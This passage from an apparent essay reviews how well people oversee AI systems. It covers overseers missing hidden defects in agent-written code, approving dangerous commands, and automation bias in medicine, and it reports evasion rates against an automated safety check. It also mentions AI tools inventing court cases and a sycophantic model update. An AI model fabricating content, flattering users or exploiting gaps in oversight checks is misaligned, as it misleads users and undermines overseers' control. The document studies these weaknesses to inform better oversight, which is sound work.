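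Blaming developers requires the further assumption that the systems involved reflect the preferences of the developers surveyed. Those developers may not have built any of the systems, and their preferences may not match what other developers designed. In the legal cases, for example, AI tools invented court decisions. The study calls this "imaginative" behaviour, but it is hard to believe that anyone designed a legal research tool to make up cases.

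The rule can also miss designers' errors. If developers and workers want the same trait and the system lacks it, the study attributes the incident to other causes. The GPT-4o update would probably fall into this group, since OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model either. Yet a system that does not do what its designers intended is a clear case of designer error. The study is mainly meant to detect designers who wanted the wrong thing, and it offers little information about designers who failed to build what they intended.

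There is better evidence about one particular developer, Amazon. It used software to dismiss delivery drivers, largely on the basis of punctuality, and the software penalised them for traffic and bad weather. An engineer told the press that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage". This does suggest that the design was at fault, but if Amazon knowingly accepted the harm, the design was as much a choice as an error.

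### How others have extended Bainbridge

Endsley proposes five ironies of AI. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, is outdated because AI has since improved. In 2023 she wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information it had and predict likely words, and she repeated the general point in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*. The improvement does not weaken her other ironies, most of which describe problems that get worse as AI becomes more capable.

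Her fourth irony is that more intelligent systems are more obscure, so people are less able to find the systems' limitations and biases. Of her ironies, this is the most directly about designers' errors. Her second irony is that people understand a system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. This applies to both designers and overseers. An overseer's understanding can also go out of date if the system keeps learning.

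The other two ironies mainly concern the people who oversee the AI. People can often compensate for an unreliable system by paying more attention when it is likely to struggle. Endsley's third irony is that they do this less well as AI becomes more capable, partly because they misjudge their own awareness. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Her fifth irony is that natural, confident language removes clues people use to decide what to trust, such as the source of a claim, though designers could restore some of these clues.

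*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) is mostly about users' work. Its main point is that people move from producing work to evaluating it, and find it harder to judge something they did not make. In one experiment it cites, programmers using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, failed to complete their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. That productivity result comes from an early tool and is weak evidence about current ones. But the shift to evaluation has gone further with agents, which can complete a whole piece of work.

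Even an expert programmer may understand generated code poorly, because programmers usually learn how code works by writing it. This differs from the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds the more familiar worry about skills, applying the phrase "Oversight degrades the overseer" to people who supervise agents.

Simkute and colleagues touch on designers' errors when they discuss bugs. AI coding tools can introduce subtle bugs that a person writing the code by hand would not, and programmers often struggle to tell whether a fault is theirs or the tool's. Until they know, they cannot tell whether to reword the request, repair the code or stop using the tool for that task.

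## Can the people overseeing AI catch its errors?

People often miss an AI system's errors when nothing draws attention to them. In two studies from 2026, overseers caught 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code and 14% of its dangerous commands. But catch rates vary widely with the task and the kind of check, and a low rate does not mean people would do better without the AI.

### Hidden defects in code

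Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote a function for each task, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on new examples or question the agent before handing it in. The code had to pass automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. A third of the functions were correct, a third failed the checks, and a third passed them despite containing a defect. In one billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

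Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They seldom failed for lack of effort, since in 65 cases they did more than run the required checks. But in 23 of those cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

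Bainbridge's concern about attention explains only part of this. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though fixing a defect also takes time. Her point that an operator must know what correct behaviour looks like fits the results better. The six beginners caught 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers 57%, while people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

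People can get better at catching AI errors. Participants' catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests. Some said the results had made them suspect a trap, and few people in ordinary work learn so quickly what they missed. The effect of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

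### Approving an agent's actions

Agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming tool approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of how attentive they are, because most requests are probably safe.

The company therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in Mackworth's vigilance studies, although the testers had to answer every request rather than just watch for a rare signal.

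Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, and developers with their own files at stake might take more care. But they would have to refuse dangerous commands almost four times as often as the testers did to catch even half of them.

People can also oversee an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approval but interrupted it more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, which would not help them catch an error that looks fine.

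### Wrong advice in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

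Automation bias can coexist with a large overall benefit. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A citation that seemed to support the model's answer made physicians trust that answer more, whether or not it was right. Physicians whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without such a citation but only 35% of the time with one. Those whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time without such a citation and 77% of the time with one.

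### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people struggle to catch the errors of the AI agents they oversee. Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so people have to supervise it while it works. They must judge plans and commands that arrive faster than they can read them, while also trying to do their own work. They tire and start approving without looking. Over time, they also do less of the work themselves and lose the skills they need to judge it. Developers may then treat careless approvals as a sign of success and train the next system on them, which would favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right.

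The evidence for fatigue is fairly good, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment adds to it. Unlike lost skill, though, fatigue within a session may pass after a rest.

The most discussed measurement of skill loss is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, experienced doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) explains that this finding is contested because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. It also notes that calculators, an older technology, improved students'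 mathematical skills in two meta-analyses of classroom studies.

Mitchell and her co-authors also cite a brain-recording study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. The study had 54 participants and tested writing rather than oversight, and critics have since published objections to its analysis. The claim that people who lose skill will miss more errors rests mainly on older automation research, such as studies in which pilots' manual flying declined less than their ability to diagnose failures. The effect on training is a hypothesis. None of these studies followed the same overseers for months to see whether they caught a smaller share of errors.

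One objection is that people will learn when to trust AI, as they did with search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. In the programming experiment, participants did better after learning how their earlier work had turned out, but experience with agents made no difference. This suggests that people can learn to oversee AI if they find out what they missed, but not merely by using it more.

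### Would the AI do better alone?

A low catch rate does little damage if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Of those 120, 12 met the trial's definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is 10% of the observations where the model was wrong but 0.2% of all observations. Harm was therefore rare mainly because the model was rarely wrong. Diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse.

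People can also override an AI's correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, one of them from 2026, in which physicians using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Margondai and colleagues find the same problem in wider research on human-AI teams, where simply combining the two often produces worse results than the stronger partner alone. Most of that research used simpler systems than today's, but better AI gives people more correct answers that they could wrongly override. In the error-rate model from the first section, wrongful overrides do more harm as the automation's error rate falls.

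These results do not refute Bainbridge, because average performance can improve while performance during failures gets worse. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that greater automation improved routine performance but made people do worse when the automation failed. The average matters most when errors are frequent and minor, but it is a poor guide when one failure could kill hundreds of people.

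Bainbridge's operators also had to rescue a process while it was running, whereas people can pause, rerun or test much office work. The Lion Air crews had minutes to respond to MCAS, while the programmers could run any test they liked before handing in their code. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes oversight that can stop a decision before it takes effect from later review, which can only improve future decisions. Later review is often enough for code, since a team can restore an earlier version, but not for leaked passwords or a payment that nobody can recover.

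Extra time removes much of Bainbridge's concern about sudden takeovers. It does not tell the overseer which test to run.

### What the law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, overseers should be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Baum and Laux argue that such oversight requires a person with a real capacity to intervene, not just a person in the right position.

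These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a 2026 amendment delayed them, along with most other requirements for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. One reason for the delay was to give companies technical standards to work from.

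Ben Green objected to this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because a human check makes them look safe. A regulator who accepts a risky system because a person will check it is reasoning as Boeing did when it counted on pilots to correct MCAS. Passi and Singh add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseers may take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

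The catch rates above support Green where oversight means approving a long series of requests. They are weaker evidence against oversight in general, because designers can change the overseer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention and actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An organisation can also test its oversight by planting known errors and counting how many of them overseers catch. This best reply from Green's critics is close to his own proposal that agencies produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

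However, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and knowing about a weakness is a poor substitute for such a requirement. The programmers knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects.

### Which remedies raise the catch rate?

Better interfaces can make oversight more bearable, but they may not make it more accurate. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. After two months, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, for instance by length, and share interesting ones with each other. The tutors valued both features but still found the work repetitive and doubted that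 their comments made any difference. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Tutors who choose what to review could even catch fewer errors, if the conversations they prefer contain fewer of them.

The evidence for deliberately slowing people down is more direct. Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that making people think before they accept AI advice reduced their overreliance on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends one way to do this, which is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. But the physicians in the citation study had answered unaided first, and they still abandoned many correct answers when wrong advice came with a supporting citation. Users may also dislike systems that slow them down.

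Adding approval requests does not always improve oversight, since Anthropic's testers grew less careful as the number of requests increased. Asking about fewer, larger decisions may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of requests for single actions. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but it does show that they are reading the plans.

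Applied to AI, Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills is regular practice without it. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that skill helps people catch errors, but the evidence is weak because the two groups had only 13 people combined. It also doesn't show how much practice skilled people need to keep their skills.

The largest measured gain comes from automatic checks. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Such a check also has to let harmless actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which a strict first stage missed 6.6% of dangerous actions from real use but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a second, more careful stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the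 miss rates are rough. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

People also design automatic checks, so the checks can contain designer errors too. If the same company builds the agent and the check, or uses similar models for both, a situation that misleads one may mislead the other. A person will not necessarily catch what the check misses. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's check let through, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch, though six is a small number to judge from.

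Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm fails applies to these checks too. In the programming experiment, one participant saw the tests and required checks pass and "assumed the solution was correct". Outsiders can look for such failures by attacking the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this with Anthropic's check, and after improvements the share of its simulated attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. But like Bainbridge's simulators, such tests cover only the failures somebody thought to include.
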